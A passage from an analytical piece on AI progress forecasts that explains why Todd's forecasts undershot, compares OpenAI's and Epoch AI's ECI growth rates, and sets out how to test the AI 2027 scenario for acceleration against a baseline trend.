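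Todd's explanation of his errors is close to the first case. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts assumed a rate between the old and new ones. The faster trend continued. If the old rate was one doubling every seven months and the new rate was one every four, a forecast halfway between the two growth rates would give a pace ratio of 1.27 even without further acceleration. Other forecasters who made the same assumption would have missed in the same direction, so the number of forecasts that were too low adds little evidence.

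OpenAI's data are another example of how forecasts can fail while growth changes little. According to the Russian article, the company's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI's figure for the industry is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 1.2 times as high, though the two series cover different models and overlapping periods. Over much the same time, Todd's FrontierMath forecast fell behind by a factor of nearly 4.

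The third case is closer to AI 2027, which assumed that AI research would speed up. A grade of 65% or 75% could therefore occur with real acceleration, steady growth or a slowdown, depending on how fast the scenario predicted each measure would grow. To test for acceleration, the analyst should also make a forecast that only extends the baseline trend, with a range around it, and check whether later results fall above that range.
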